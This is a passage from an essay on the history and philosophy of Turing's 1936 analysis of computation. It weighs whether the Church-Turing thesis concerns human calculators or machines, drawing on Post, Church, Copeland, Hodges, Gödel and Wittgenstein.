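Turing stated the thesis itself elsewhere in the same text, writing that no task people would call "rule of thumb" or "purely mechanical" is beyond his machines. On its own, this statement is ambiguous, because "purely mechanical" could describe what a person does without thinking or what a mechanism does.

Two years later, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) told readers of the philosophical journal *Mind* that digital computers are intended to carry out any operations that a human computer could do. The human computer follows fixed rules and has "no authority to deviate" from them. Turing supposed that these rules are in a book, which the employer changes for each new job. He admitted that this "book of rules" was a convenient fiction, because real human computers remember what they have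 to do. The fiction is useful because it puts everything specific to the job into the book, so a machine needs only the ability to read and obey the rules to take over from the person.

The most detailed comparison is in Turing's (1951) *Programmers' Handbook (1st Edition) for the Manchester Electronic Computer Mark II*. He began by saying that electronic computers are meant for any "rule of thumb process" that a person could have carried out by working "in a disciplined but unintelligent manner". This helps with the ambiguity of 1948, because Turing explains what a machine does by rule of thumb in terms of what a person could have done.

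He then matched the person's equipment to the parts of the computer. The universal Turing machine of 1936 fits into the same scheme, except that it has no separate parts for arithmetic or communication:

| Human computer | Universal Turing machine | Manchester computer |
|---|---|---|
| Paper for results | Tape | Store |
| Paper with the instructions | Coded table on the tape | Store |
| The person who obeys the instructions | The machine's own fixed table and states | Control |
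| Desk calculating machine | None | Arithmetic circuits |
| Ears and voice, for dealing with the employer | None | Input and output |

Turing limited how much of the person the control represents. If it had to represent everything a human computer might do, he wrote, it would be a formidably complicated circuit. The control can be simple because the human computer only has to obey written instructions, which can be made completely explicit. The second edition of the handbook (Turing and Brooker, 1952) repeats the passage almost unchanged.

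By the time Turing wrote these later texts, nine to fifteen years after 1936, he was explaining real machines to people who had never used one. Many of his readers knew what human computers did, so the comparison was a natural way to teach them. In 1936, by contrast, he had used the machine to analyse the person. The later texts therefore can't establish what first gave him the idea. But they do show that over fifteen years he habitually described what digital computers do by reference to a person following rules, whether he was writing for logicians, engineers, philosophers or programmers.

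### Post's worker

The American logician Emil Post independently published a very similar analysis in 1936. He submitted his paper in October, about five months after Turing submitted his. Post described a worker who moves along an endless row of boxes, each either empty or marked with a single stroke. The worker can determine whether the box he is in has a mark, mark it, erase the mark, or move one box to the right or left. He follows "a fixed unalterable set of directions", as the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes Post.

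For example, these four directions tell the worker how to add 1 to a number written as a row of strokes, if he starts at the left end of the row:

1. Determine whether the box is marked. If it is, follow direction 2. If it is not, follow direction 3.
2. Move one box to the right, then follow direction 1.
3. Mark the box, then follow direction 4.
4. Stop.

If the row has three strokes, the worker moves past them, marks the fourth box and stops, which leaves four strokes. The boxes correspond to the squares of Turing's tape. Post didn't need to mention states of mind, because the number of the direction the worker is following serves the same purpose as the state of a Turing machine.

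A square on Turing's tape can hold any symbol from a finite list, while Post's boxes can only be marked or unmarked, but this makes no difference to what either model can calculate. Post's paper also doesn't describe a universal machine or prove that the decision problem is unsolvable. In the early 1920s Post had devised a system that he later compared to Turing's universal machine, but his account of it did not appear until 1965. Turing acknowledged Post's paper in 1950, when he called Turing machines "the logical computing machines introduced by Post and the author".

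Post's version has no machine, only a person and some boxes. Simplifying what a person does when following written rules can therefore lead to something very close to a Turing machine, so such a simple device need not come from thinking about machinery. This makes it more believable that Turing got there in the same way, but it is not evidence of what he was thinking in Cambridge in 1935, because two people can reach the same design from different starting points.

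Post's paper also adds little to the justification of the thesis, because Post didn't derive his worker's five acts from the limits of human sight and memory, as Turing derived his machine's operations in section 9. Post called Church's definition of effective calculability a "working hypothesis" and complained that presenting it as a definition hid the need for "its continual verification". The claim that Post's worker can do everything a human computer can needs the same verification.

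### Gandy, Sieg, Shagrir and Copeland

Gandy and Sieg largely gave the human reading its present form. Gandy, Turing's only doctoral student, wrote in 1980 that both Church and Turing had in mind "calculation by an abstract human being". He also saw that machines that work very differently from such a person needed a separate analysis, and he produced one.

Sieg agrees with Gandy about the history but is more cautious about what Turing achieved. Shagrir reports that Sieg finds argument I highly convincing, whereas Gandy saw it as a proof. Sieg also later formulated axioms that apply to both human computers and Gandy's machines. This is consistent with his view of the history, because a later theory may cover both even if Turing analysed only human computers.

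Many scholars read Turing's analysis as an account of what machines can compute, which Szabó, who wrote his dissertation under Sieg, calls "a clear misinterpretation". He thinks the analysis was new and persuasive because Turing directly examined a person calculating and that person's cognitive limits. Gödel, Church and others had instead studied how to work out the values of a function inside a formal calculus.

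Shagrir named this view the Gandy-Sieg account and accepts it for 1936, but he argues that the meaning of "effective computation" has changed since then. Computer scientists now use the term for computation by any finite machine, and their textbooks state the Church-Turing thesis accordingly. In his 2000 textbook, for instance, Owen Astrachan describes the thesis as the claim that all computers have the same power in theory. Shagrir therefore distinguishes a human version of the thesis from a machine version. Turing's argument supports the human version, so the machine version needs separate support.

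In *The Broad Conception of Computation*, Copeland calls it a myth that Turing set a limit on what machines can compute. He reads the 1936 paper as setting a limit on what people can do by following rules, while leaving open whether some machine could do more. He distinguishes procedures that a machine can carry out from procedures that a person can follow, and gives the quantum Turing machine as an example. A person with only pencil and paper cannot perform some of its basic operations, even though it computes only Turing-computable functions. The two kinds of procedure therefore differ, even if machines can compute no function that people cannot.

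Shagrir and Copeland agree about what Turing argued, but they would judge Astrachan's textbook differently. On Shagrir's view, the textbook reports what the thesis now means in computer science. Copeland thinks it is misleading to give Turing's and Church's names to claims they never made, because readers will assume that the arguments of 1936 support those claims.

*The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook*, on Hodges's website, agrees with Copeland in presenting Turing as arguing that his formalism covers anything a human being could do by a definite method. Hodges and Copeland disagree over whether Turing meant to limit machines as well. Copeland holds that the thesis was never meant to apply to machines, and Hodges disputes this.

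On that question, the human reading has to rely partly on what Turing did not write. He did not need to state a limit on all machines to answer Hilbert, and Copeland finds no text in which Turing does so. But Turing may have believed in such a limit without stating it. Copeland accepts, in the Stanford Encyclopedia, that nobody knows whether Turing would have agreed to it if asked.

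## The evidence that Turing also had machines in mind

Unlike Post, Turing included a machine in his definition of the computable numbers. He opened "On Computable Numbers" by describing them as the real numbers whose decimals are "calculable by finite means". By the end of the paragraph he had made this more definite, saying that a number is computable "if its decimal can be written down by a machine". Neither sentence mentions a person. Müller (2011), in *On the Possibilities of Hypercomputing Supertasks*, quotes both in arguing that Turing meant his thesis to apply to machines as well as people.

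But the second sentence is a definition, and the thesis is a claim about what the definition covers. Turing could define "computable" however he liked, but he then had to argue that the numbers he had defined include all those that people would naturally regard as computable. The definition also refers to one particular kind of machine, which he went on to describe. If an engineer built a different kind of device that wrote out the digits of a number no Turing machine can produce, this would not refute the definition, because the number would not be computable in Turing's sense. The opening is therefore weak evidence about the scope of the thesis, though it leaves open why Turing chose a machine.

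### Newman's lecture

In a tape-recorded interview of about 1977, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Newman said he believed that "it all started" when Turing attended his lecture in 1935. He thought he had explained there that a constructive process is "a purely mechanical machine", and said he might have added that a machine could do it. According to Newman, this led Turing to ask what sort of machine, and then to try to say what "a perfectly general computing machine" would mean.

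Newman had taken this view for at least twenty years. In 1955 he wrote that Turing had embarked on "analyzing the general notion of a computing machine". Gandy objected in 1988 that this gives a false impression of Turing's approach, and section 9 of the paper supports Gandy, because Turing analyzes a person there. Hodges agrees that Turing modelled a person, but he wouldn't entirely discount Newman's sense of how Turing thought. Turing did become fascinated by machines, and he built some himself between 1937 and 1939.

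It is also unclear what Newman meant by a machine. In a 1923 paper on the foundations of mathematics, he gave axioms for "processes" and looked for a general method of finding out whether a given process halts. He proposed a "symbolic machine" that would produce numbers by carrying out such processes. This seems to have been a way of operating on symbols, not a piece of equipment. If he used "machine" the same way in 1935, he may have meant only that the work takes no thought. Nobody seems to have recorded what else he said at that point in the lecture.

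His recollection is hedged and some forty years old, but it is reasonable evidence that the lecture first led Turing to connect the decision problem with machines, though much weaker evidence that he wanted a theory of machinery. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing*, Hodges suggests that Turing modelled the machine's form on the teleprinter, which could read and punch a paper tape, and extended it so that the tape could move both ways and the machine could erase symbols. But he also says that the analysis began with a child's squared exercise book rather than any existing computing machine. Both claims could be true, since Turing could have taken the tape from the teleprinter and based his reasoning on the exercise book.

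Newman also recalled that Turing was interested "even then" in building a universal machine. The historian Leo Corry doubts this in *Turing's Pre-War Analog Computers* (2017), noting that such testimonies are late and vague, and that Turing designed two real devices before the war without using the universal machine for either. One multiplied binary numbers with electric relays, for use in a cipher, and the other was an analogue device for a problem in number theory. When Turing's friend David Champernowne heard about the universal machine in 1936, he joked that it would need the Albert Hall to house it. Still, a mathematician can prove a limit on machines without wanting to build one, so Corry's evidence does not decide whether Turing's limit applies to machines.

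### Levers and wheels

Around May 1936 Turing wrote a two-page summary of his paper in French. He left out the human computer and said that a number is computable if a machine can write its decimals. He described the machine's internal states as arrangements of levers and wheels, which sounds like real equipment. He called a machine "malicious" (*méchant*) if it eventually stops printing digits, and he repeated his result that no machine can test for this.

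Corry thinks the levers and wheels are a figure of speech. Turing relied on Cantor's diagonal argument, a method for dealing with infinite sets, and Corry says it would make little sense to use this to establish something about a physical device. This goes too far, because abstract arguments can establish facts about physical objects. Euler used one to prove that nobody can cross each of the seven bridges of Königsberg exactly once, and the result holds for people walking on real bridges. Similarly, Turing's proof applies to a brass machine if it works through a finite table and someone keeps supplying it with tape. It doesn't apply to equipment that works in some other way, and the summary contains no argument that all equipment works like this.

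Copeland takes the levers and wheels literally. In a passage that Corry quotes, Copeland writes that Turing described "not an abstract mathematical notion but a solid three-dimensional machine". Yet Copeland is also the best-known defender of the human reading. These views are compatible because a solid machine can still be a model of a clerk, just as a wooden model of a ship is a solid object. Evidence that Turing imagined a physical machine therefore does not show whether his thesis limits human calculators or machines.

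The absence of the human computer from the two-page summary of results also matters less than it might seem. Turing discussed the human computer at length in the full paper only to justify his definition, and the summary may not have had room for that justification.

### "Purely mechanical" in 1939 and "machine process" in 1947

Turing made a statement more favourable to the machine reading in his doctoral thesis, which he wrote under Church at Princeton and published in 1939. Hodges calls the passage the nearest thing there is to a joint statement of the Church-Turing thesis. Turing first said that a function is effectively calculable if some "purely mechanical process" can find its values. He added that "we may take this statement literally" and understand such a process as "one which could be carried out by a machine". He went on to say that one can describe the structures of "these machines"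 mathematically in a certain normal form, and that developing these ideas leads to his own definition of a computable function.

If "a machine" means any machine, Turing was committed to a limit on machines, because whatever a machine can calculate would be effectively calculable, and he identified the effectively calculable functions with the computable ones. A defender of the human reading can reply that "these machines" are the ones with the normal form, namely Turing machines, so the passage does not cover other kinds. The order of the sentences counts somewhat against this reply, because Turing wrote "a machine" without restriction and only afterwards mentioned the normal form. But he gave no reason to think that every machine has such a form, so the passage records at most an assumption.

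In 1947 Turing told the London Mathematical Society that he had earlier considered a type of machine with a central mechanism and an infinite memory on an infinite tape. He said one of his conclusions was that a "rule of thumb" process and a "machine process" were synonymous. Müller thinks Turing was emphasising that the process is mechanical, whoever or whatever carries it out. If "machine process" covers anything that any machine could do, the remark implies that no machine can go beyond what a person can do by rule of thumb.

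Copeland replies that Turing meant a process that his own type of machine can carry out, and that he explained the phrase this way in the lecture. On this interpretation, the remark combines the Church-Turing thesis with its easy converse, and neither is about other types of machine. Copeland's interpretation is the better one, since Turing had just described the type of machine he meant. It doesn't necessarily apply to 1939, when Turing used "machine" before he had described any type.

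### Church's reviews of Turing and Post

Church reviewed both Turing's paper and Post's for the Journal of Symbolic Logic in 1937. In the first, Church, in *Review of On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, argued in four steps:

1. A sequence of 0s and 1s is computable if it is possible to devise a computing machine that will write down as many of its terms as anyone wants, given enough time. The machine must occupy "a finite space" and have "working parts of finite size".
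2. Turing put some further restrictions on the machine for convenience, but they "obviously" cause no loss of generality.
3. In particular, a human calculator with pencil, paper and explicit instructions is a kind of Turing machine.
4. It is therefore "immediately clear" that computability in this sense can stand for effectiveness as mathematicians need it, for the decision problem, for certain problems in topology and group theory, and for any other problem of finding an algorithm.

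Church then compared Turing's definition with the two he favoured, recursiveness and lambda-definability. He wrote that those two are more suitable for use in systems of symbolic logic, but that Turing's makes the identification with effectiveness evident without any preliminary theorems. He acknowledged that Turing had worked independently of him, but thought that Turing's proof about the decision problem needed "some correction in matters of detail".

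Church's review of Post comes directly after this one. Post treated his own account of effectiveness, like Church's, as a working hypothesis. Church objected that effectiveness in the ordinary sense has no exact definition, so the hypothesis has no exact meaning either. He proposed to define effectiveness as computability "by an arbitrary machine, subject to restrictions of finiteness". He thought this definition represented the ordinary notion adequately and that adopting it would remove the need for a working hypothesis. Church's definition refers to machines, although Post's paper describes only a worker and some boxes.

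Both sides can use these reviews. Step 2 is true only if an arbitrary finite machine can do no more than a Turing machine, so Church must have believed in a limit on machines. He also needed this belief in the review of Post. If some finite machine could decide provability when no person could, his definition would count the decision problem as solved, though mathematicians would still have no method they could follow. On the other hand, Church wanted to capture effectiveness, meaning the kind of method mathematicians want when they look for an algorithm. The danger he mentions is that computability might be too narrow for this, and he responds by pointing to the human calculator. So the reviews are good evidence that Church took a limit on machines for granted, but they contain no argument for it beyond the word "obviously".

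Church's summary is weaker evidence about Turing, because it differs from what Turing wrote. As Corry notes, Church went from machines in general to the human calculator, whereas Turing went the other way. Turing also defined computability in terms of his own type of machine and did not say that every other finite machine reduces to it.

The "finite space" is a further difference. Corry, following Hodges, points out that Turing did not define computability by what machines of finite size can do, since such machines eventually repeat themselves. For example, a machine might have four states and a tape of ten squares, each blank or marked with 0 or 1. The tape can be filled in 3¹⁰ = 59,049 ways, and the machine can be scanning any of ten squares in any of four states, which makes 4 × 10 × 59,049 = 2,361,960 possible situations. After at most that many steps the machine must return to an earlier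 situation, and because its table fixes each next step, it then repeats the same cycle forever. If it outputs digits as it works and never reads them again, the digits will recur too. A number with recurring digits is rational, so this machine could never write out π, and the same holds for any other fixed length of tape.

Church presumably meant that the machine occupies a finite space at any given moment. He can't have meant that a fixed amount of space is enough for the whole calculation, because he knew that Turing's machines compute irrational numbers. Only finitely many squares of the tape have marks on them at any stage, but the number needed grows beyond any fixed limit as the calculation continues. Church's wording leaves out this distinction, which is essential to Turing's definition.

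### Hodges's argument

In *Did Church and Turing Have a Thesis about Machines?*, Hodges (2006) answers yes. The logician Peter Smith (2007), in his review of the volume in which the paper appeared, *Church's Thesis after 70 Years*, reports Hodges as arguing that, as a matter of historical fact, the founders accepted the thesis that a machine can compute a function if and only if a Turing machine can.

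Hodges gives his evidence for this in other writings. Church described computability in terms of arbitrary finite machines while Turing was working with him at Princeton, and repeated the description in 1940. Turing did not endorse it, but Corry finds no sign that he objected. In the thesis he wrote under Church's supervision, Turing said that one may take "purely mechanical" literally. He also introduced an "oracle", which supplies answers that no Turing machine can find, and insisted that it "cannot be a machine". Hodges concludes that for Turing a step beyond the computable was by definition not mechanical. In *Machines and Oracles* he attacks Copeland and Diane Proudfoot for presenting the oracle as something engineers might build.

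Other logicians of the time described Turing's result as one about machines. Big Questions Online's *What Did Turing Establish About the Limits of Computers* (2013) recounts a lecture that Gödel gave in the United States in 1939. He asked his audience to imagine typing a formula into a machine and turning a crank. A bell would ring if the formula was provable and stay silent if it wasn't. Gödel said Turing had established that no such machine is possible. As with Church, there is no sign that Turing objected to Gödel's remarks. About ten years later, von Neumann wrote that Turing had wanted "a general definition of what is meant by a computing automaton", in an article quoted in *Computing Machinery* (2012), a chapter on Turing's work.

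Alister Watson, a mathematician at Turing's college, described the work differently. He wrote in 1938 that the theory was essentially about mathematical expressions, and that Turing had put it "in a rather striking way in terms of machines". Hodges himself, according to Corry, thinks it likely that these logicians were using "machine" loosely, for mechanical processes in general. This weakens the evidence from Church and Gödel. If by "machine" they meant only something that follows rules without thinking, they had not considered devices that work in other ways.

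Hodges also concedes that neither Church nor Turing analysed the general concept of a machine with working parts. He is surprised that Turing, who knew a good deal about quantum mechanics, said nothing about the physics of his machines between 1936 and 1939. Turing's first systematic discussion of what a machine is dates from 1948. So the founders assumed the thesis that Hodges attributes to them, and he does not claim that they argued for it.

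Copeland replied to Hodges in the same volume. He argued that because the decision problem asks for a procedure that people can carry out, Turing's negative answer is "consistent with the claim that some machine may nevertheless be able to decide" every formula. Smith admits that he is "not one for historical minutiae", but he thinks Copeland clearly has the better of the exchange. Copeland is right that Turing's argument doesn't establish a limit on all machines, but Church and Turing may still have believed in one, since people often believe more than they have proved. The reviews support Hodges's view of what Church believed. His evidence about Turing is the passage of 1939 and Turing's silence, which is weak evidence because speaking up might have meant contradicting Church, his supervisor.

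Hodges and Copeland also disagree about whether Turing later changed his mind. In *Alan Turing*, a paper on the logical and physical basis of computing, Hodges (2007) says that Turing limited his discussion in 1936 to a person carrying out a mechanical process, but held from 1945 on that all mental processes are computable. Copeland rejects the claim that Turing's view changed. If Hodges is right, a remark Turing made in 1947 or 1948 might reflect his later view, so neither side could safely use it to interpret the 1936 paper.

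### Müller's objection

Müller accepts one of Copeland's main pieces of evidence, that in the 1930s a "computer" was a person. But he replies that calculating machines had existed for centuries, and that Turing "of all people" must have been aware that a programmable one was possible. Liesbeth De Mol, who revised the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Turing machines in May 2025, draws the opposite conclusion from the same history. The machines that existed, such as desk calculators and the differential analyser, could compute only a narrow range of things, and people used them as aids in human computing. De Mol therefore finds it unsurprising that Turing formalised human rather than machine computation. She regards versions of the thesis that mention modern computers as later interpretations. Müller may well be right about what Turing could imagine, but section 9 supports De Mol,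 because Turing analysed a person there.

Müller also finds it odd that the decision problem should be unsolvable for humans but not for machines. That would be odd if machines had to follow the same kind of instructions as people, but Shagrir's imagined supermachine, which decides formulas when no human could, need not work that way.

In his most pointed criticism, he suspects that Copeland limits the thesis to humans mainly so that Church and Turing will not turn out to be wrong if some machine can calculate more than a Turing machine. Even if this were true of Copeland, it would not explain why others hold the same view. Gandy read the 1936 paper as an analysis of human calculation, and his later work on machines generally supports the limit that Church assumed, so he had no need to protect the thesis from more powerful machines. Shagrir calls the account he attributes to Gandy and Sieg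 the dominant one, so the human reading does not depend on Copeland's reasons for holding it.

Müller and Copeland also disagree less than they seem to. Copeland often argues against what he calls the maximality thesis, that Turing machines can compute every function that any machine can generate from a finite input and a finite program. Müller agrees that this thesis is false, and calls it a "straw man". The thesis he defends applies to machines only when they carry out an algorithm, a definite rule with finitely many instructions, in separate steps. He excludes analogue devices, some of which he thinks can compute functions that are not Turing-computable. But if a human computer could follow the same instructions as the machine, the human version of the thesis already covers the machine, because the human would get the same results with enough time and paper. The two would still disagree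 about a device that carries out infinitely many steps in a finite time. Copeland counts it as a possible machine that can compute more than a Turing machine can, while Müller argues that it could not deliver an answer without contradiction.

### Scope and the missing documents

Of the four questions about origin, purpose, justification and scope, the two camps dispute only scope. Hodges agrees with Copeland that Turing justified his definition by analysing a person. He describes Turing's purpose as capturing "the most general mechanical process as carried out by a human being", which fits Copeland's view. Nobody knows enough about the origin to sustain a dispute. The camps disagree about whether Turing, when he wrote "machine" without qualification, assumed that his limit holds for every machine.

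Drafts from 1935 or a student's notes on Newman's lecture would help to explain where Turing's idea came from. Hodges regrets that Turing left no indication of how he developed his ideas that year. The closest thing Hodges mentions is Turing's manuscript on normal numbers, whose digits are evenly distributed in every base. Champernowne had shown in 1933 that 0.123456789101112… has this property in base ten, and Turing was looking for a more general construction. The manuscript contains the phrase "a mechanical process", so it may be connected with his work on computability. But Turing wrote it on the backs of six pages from the typescript of "On Computable Numbers", so it dates from 1936 or later and is not evidence of how he first came to the idea.

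To settle whether Turing also had machines in mind, historians would need a record of his reaction to Church's claim that the restrictions on Turing's machines cause no loss of generality. This might be a letter, a note on a copy of the review, or a draft of the 1939 passage with Church's comments. Turing was at Princeton from September 1936 to July 1938, so he and Church may have discussed the claim only in person. Without such a document, Turing's silence could mean that he agreed with Church or didn't think the point was worth raising.

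## What the limits on the human computer rest on

Turing's argument I applies only to a human computer who has a bounded view and finitely many relevant states of mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses where these limits come from. They may be facts about human eyes and memory, or they may follow from what an effective method is. If they are facts about people, the argument for the Church-Turing thesis depends partly on psychology, so a discovery about memory could in principle weaken it, but not if the limits are part of the definition of an effective method.

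The limit on the number of states of mind is essential to Turing's theorem. Suppose a clerk has a separate state of mind for every whole number. She starts in state 0 at the left end of a row of strokes and goes up one state for each stroke she passes. After n strokes she is in state n, and her table gives the digit to write, 0 or 1. Because the table has infinitely many rows, it can contain the right answer for every n to any yes-or-no question about n, including whether the nth Turing machine ever prints a 0. With a table for that question, she calculates something that no Turing machine can, although she meets all of Turing's other conditions by looking at one square at a time, moving one square at a time and using only a few symbols.

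### Facts about people or part of the definition

Turing wrote as if the limits were facts about people, and Shagrir thinks that human sensory and cognitive capacities justify the conditions "quite convincingly". Shagrir is right about the symbols, because of Turing's argument about patches of ink. Turing's parallel claim about states of mind, that some of an infinite number would be too close to tell apart, is weaker, because infinitely many things need not be close together. There are infinitely many whole numbers, for example, and no two of them are less than one apart. Infinitely many symbols would be crowded because each must fit inside the square, but Turing named nothing that would confine states of mind in a similar way.

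Dresner gives a better reason in *Turing on Computation, Memory and Behavior*, which is that people calculate in public, by writing on paper. Other people can judge whether someone is following a rule only if there is a finite set of rules to judge her by, and she can pass on her method only if it is finite. Kleene had made the same point in 1987 with an imaginary character called Smarty Pants, who claims he can calculate a function by rules already fixed but can't explain them, because they cover infinitely many possible states of his expanding mind. Kleene rejected the claim because a method that nobody can communicate is not effective.

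Dresner believes that Turing already held this view in 1936. Argument III, in which a written note replaces the state of mind, fits this reading well, but Turing's remark about confusing states that are close together does not fit it, because that remark concerns what a person can keep apart in her own mind rather than what she can explain to someone else. Dresner's account is therefore better as a way to repair Turing's argument than as a description of what Turing thought.

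In *Gödel on Turing on Computability*, Shagrir (2006) writes that Gödel also took finiteness to be part of the definition. In a formal system, mechanical operations on formulas completely replace reasoning, so the procedures have to be finite and mechanical, whatever human minds are like. On this view, Turing's appeal to human limitations was unnecessary. Working from Gödel's unpublished notes, Cassou-Noguès (2008) finds that before 1937 Gödel already called a procedure mechanical if its rules do not depend on what the symbols mean.

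The definition of an effective method explains the finite number of states better than it explains the bounded view. The instruction "if the formula on this page is provable, write 1" is short and has an exact meaning, but it can't count as a single step because carrying it out would take insight. The definition doesn't specify which steps take insight, and the obvious way to find out is to ask what an ordinary person can do at a glance. So the bounded view rests partly on facts about people, though not on precise ones, since any fixed number of squares will do.

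### Gödel's developing mind

Gödel called Turing's definition of a formal system "precise and unquestionably adequate". But *Turing's philosophical error?*, by the logician Wilfrid Hodges (not Turing's biographer), describes Gödel as spending much of his career looking for gaps in Turing's argument. In 1972 Gödel published a short note headed "A philosophical error in Turing's work", which Chen (2022) prints in full in *Intuition and Ingenuity*.

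Gödel took Turing to have argued that mental procedures cannot go beyond mechanical ones. He replied that the mind is "not static, but constantly developing". People understand abstract terms more precisely as they use them, and they keep coming to understand new ones. There may be a systematic way to bring about this development, which could then form part of a procedure. The number of distinguishable states of mind would be finite at every stage but could grow without limit as the procedure continued, so a person might calculate a function that is not Turing-computable.

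Gödel's example was the search for stronger axioms of infinity in set theory. The basic axiom states that there is an infinite set. Stronger ones assert the existence of sets so large that the earlier axioms cannot prove they exist, and they settle some questions about whole numbers that the earlier axioms left open. Gödel thought that mathematicians find such axioms by working out what the concept of a set contains. He admitted that nobody understood this process well enough to turn it into a well-defined procedure.

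The clerk with a state for every number fits Gödel's description, because she uses only n + 1 states on a row of n strokes, and this number grows without limit. But the growth alone does not put her beyond a Turing machine. Suppose she works out each new row of her table from the earlier rows, by a rule that a Turing machine could follow. A machine with a fixed number of states can then write the new rows on its tape as needed and look up what to do, much as the universal machine does. The logician Hao Wang, who recorded many of Gödel's views in conversation, made this point in reply. Whether the mind goes beyond a Turing machine therefore depends on whether it develops in a computable way, not on how many states it reaches. Copeland (2008), in *The Mathematical Objection*, raises the same issue by asking about the sequence of new methods that idealised mathematicians would produce over time.

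Gödel therefore needed a development that is systematic but not computable, and he expected to find it in the understanding of meaning. Judson Webb, who introduced the note in Gödel's collected works, thinks this is the real challenge to Turing. Turing had said that a person can avoid complicated states of mind by writing down more symbols, but the state of grasping an abstract concept might be impossible to write down. Chen agrees that this was Gödel's doubt. Neither Webb nor Gödel gives an example of such a state and a function that someone could calculate with it.

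Gödel also told Wang that Turing's argument would be valid if there is no mind separate from matter and the brain works basically like a digital computer. One could replace the second assumption with the assumption that the observable consequences of physical laws have only finite precision. These assumptions supply what was missing from Turing's remark about states that are too close together. If every state of mind is a state of a brain of limited size, and differences below some threshold have no effect, then only finitely many states can matter.

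Gödel thought it very likely that the brain works basically like a digital computer, and practically certain that physical laws have finite precision in their observable consequences. He rejected only the assumption that there is no mind separate from matter, which he considered a prejudice of the time. He expected science to disprove it, perhaps by showing that the brain has too few nerve cells to do what the mind observably does. Neuroscientists have not shown this in the half-century since.

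### Whether the objection affects the thesis

Kleene called Gödel's suggestion "pie in the sky". He held that an algorithm is a fixed set of instructions that one person can convey completely to another before the calculation starts. A mind that changes its understanding of the instructions along the way no longer follows a fixed rule. Suppose the instructions contain the word "set", and two clerks come to understand it differently as they work. They may then write different digits without either making a mistake. The instructions were not exact, so they were never an effective method.

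This is a good answer to anyone who offers Gödel's procedure as a counterexample to the Church-Turing thesis. Chen points out that Gödel himself did not offer it as one. In a 1965 postscript, Gödel wrote that the question of finite non-mechanical procedures "has nothing whatsoever to do with" whether Turing's definition is adequate. He accepted the thesis for mechanical procedures and asked whether people also have non-mechanical ones.

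Gödel's criticism of Turing is fair only if Turing meant to set a limit on the mind in general. Sieg (2013), in *Gödel’s Philosophical Challenge (to Turing)*, replies that Turing had no such aim, and that the machines codify procedures people can carry out without using their higher cognitive capacities. Turing's wording supports this, because he supposed only that the states of mind "which need to be taken into account" are finite in number, so a mathematician may have any number of others.

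Copeland and Shagrir (2013), in *Turing versus Gödel on computability and the mind*, defend Turing with another passage from 1936. Turing defined an infinite sequence δ whose nth digit is 1 if n is the code of a circle-free machine and 0 if it isn't. No Turing machine can produce δ, because none can test for circle-freeness. But Turing wrote that, as far as anyone then knew, people might be able to calculate as many of its digits as they liked, though "not by a uniform process". After a certain number of digits, they would need an essentially new method. Turing had therefore allowed for a mind that develops new methods, which is close to what Gödel accused him of disregarding completely. He had claimed only that no single effective method yields the whole sequence.

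Other commentators have tried to reconcile Gödel's praise with his criticism by applying them to different arguments of Turing's. Webb attributes to the logician Solomon Feferman the view that Gödel rejected argument I, which relies on states of mind, but accepted argument III, which uses written notes instead. Chen finds this artificial, because Gödel criticised Turing's reasoning as a whole and Turing presented argument III as a modification of argument I. The division is also unnecessary, because Gödel could consistently accept Turing's definition of a mechanical procedure and deny that it covers everything a mind can do.

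### Wittgenstein on "humans who calculate"

Ludwig Wittgenstein, who had discussed these subjects with Turing in Cambridge before the war, wrote in July 1947 that Turing's "machines" are "humans who calculate". A University of Göttingen talk abstract, *Wittgenstein, Turing and Gödel*, asks whether he meant to embrace or reject Turing's model.

The philosopher Stuart Shanker reads the remark as a criticism. A person who calculates follows a rule, so she can make mistakes, correct them and justify a step by citing the rule. None of this applies to a machine, which passes from one state to the next because of how its parts are built. On Shanker's reading, Turing described a person following rules, renamed her a machine, and then seemed to have found that machines calculate. Wittgenstein did have similar doubts. In his writings on mathematics, he imagined a calculating machine that had come into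 existence by accident. An animal walks over its keys and it works out 25 × 20. He asked whether such a machine calculates.

Shanker also believes that behaviourism, which explains the mind by outward behaviour alone, had affected Turing's thinking since 1936. Dresner disagrees. He grants that Turing often wrote of the computer's "behaviour", but strict behaviourists would not have accepted an analysis in which states of mind help to determine each step.

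Juliet Floyd connects the remark with the foundations of mathematics and does not treat it as an attack. She interprets Wittgenstein's later work in light of his reading of "On Computable Numbers" and his discussions with Turing from 1937 to 1939. Wittgenstein went on to say that Turing's results could also be expressed as games, and that the interesting games would be ones whose rules lead a player to a nonsensical instruction. For example, a player might be told to "Go on in the same way" after getting into a circle, where the order no longer makes sense. Right after this, Wittgenstein wrote out his own variant of Cantor's diagonal proof.

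Turing's machine H runs into the same difficulty when it reaches its own number and has to imitate itself. For a human player, this would be like drawing a card that reads "do what this card tells you to do", where every word is clear but there is nothing to do. The proof that no machine can test for circle-freeness can therefore be understood as a result about instructions, without reference to machinery.

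The context supports Floyd, because the sentences around the remark are about orders that cannot be followed, not about whether machines think. Lupacchini (2026), in *Wittgenstein, Turing, and the Intelligence of Games*, also holds that the remark captures the core of Turing's argument for his definition. Shanker's argument may still be right, whatever Wittgenstein meant in this passage. It does not affect the 1936 theorem, which requires only that the machine write the same symbols as the person. But Shanker's argument is a problem for anyone who concludes from the theorem that the machine understands or follows rules as the person does.

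### Paper or memory

In 1936 Turing compared the machine's tape to paper, although computer scientists usually describe it as memory. He wrote that the machine can "effectively remember" symbols it has already scanned by changing its internal state. In the addition of 478 and 256, the state "carry 1" corresponds to what the clerk remembers, and the digits on the tape to what she has written down. Dresner argues that Turing's appeal to the limits of memory makes sense only if the internal states, rather than the tape, represent the clerk's memory. The tape is the one part of the machine without a limit, so it can't represent a limited human memory.

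By 1948 Turing was describing the same machine as having "an infinite memory capacity" in the form of its tape. Dresner sees this as a real change of view and thinks Turing's wartime experience with machines may partly explain it. But Turing may have mostly changed his vocabulary. In 1950 he still said that a digital computer's store corresponds to the human computer's paper, and that part of the store corresponds to her memory only to the extent that she calculates in her head.

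The difference matters more in psychology. Many psychologists and philosophers who compare the mind to a computer put the tape inside the head. Hilary Putnam imagined sense organs that print reports on the tape, and Jerry Fodor thought psychologists should study how the mind handles such internal symbols, whatever they refer to in the outside world. Wells argues in *The External Tape Hypothesis* that this is a poor use of Turing's analysis. He treats the environment as the tape and the brain as the finite control.

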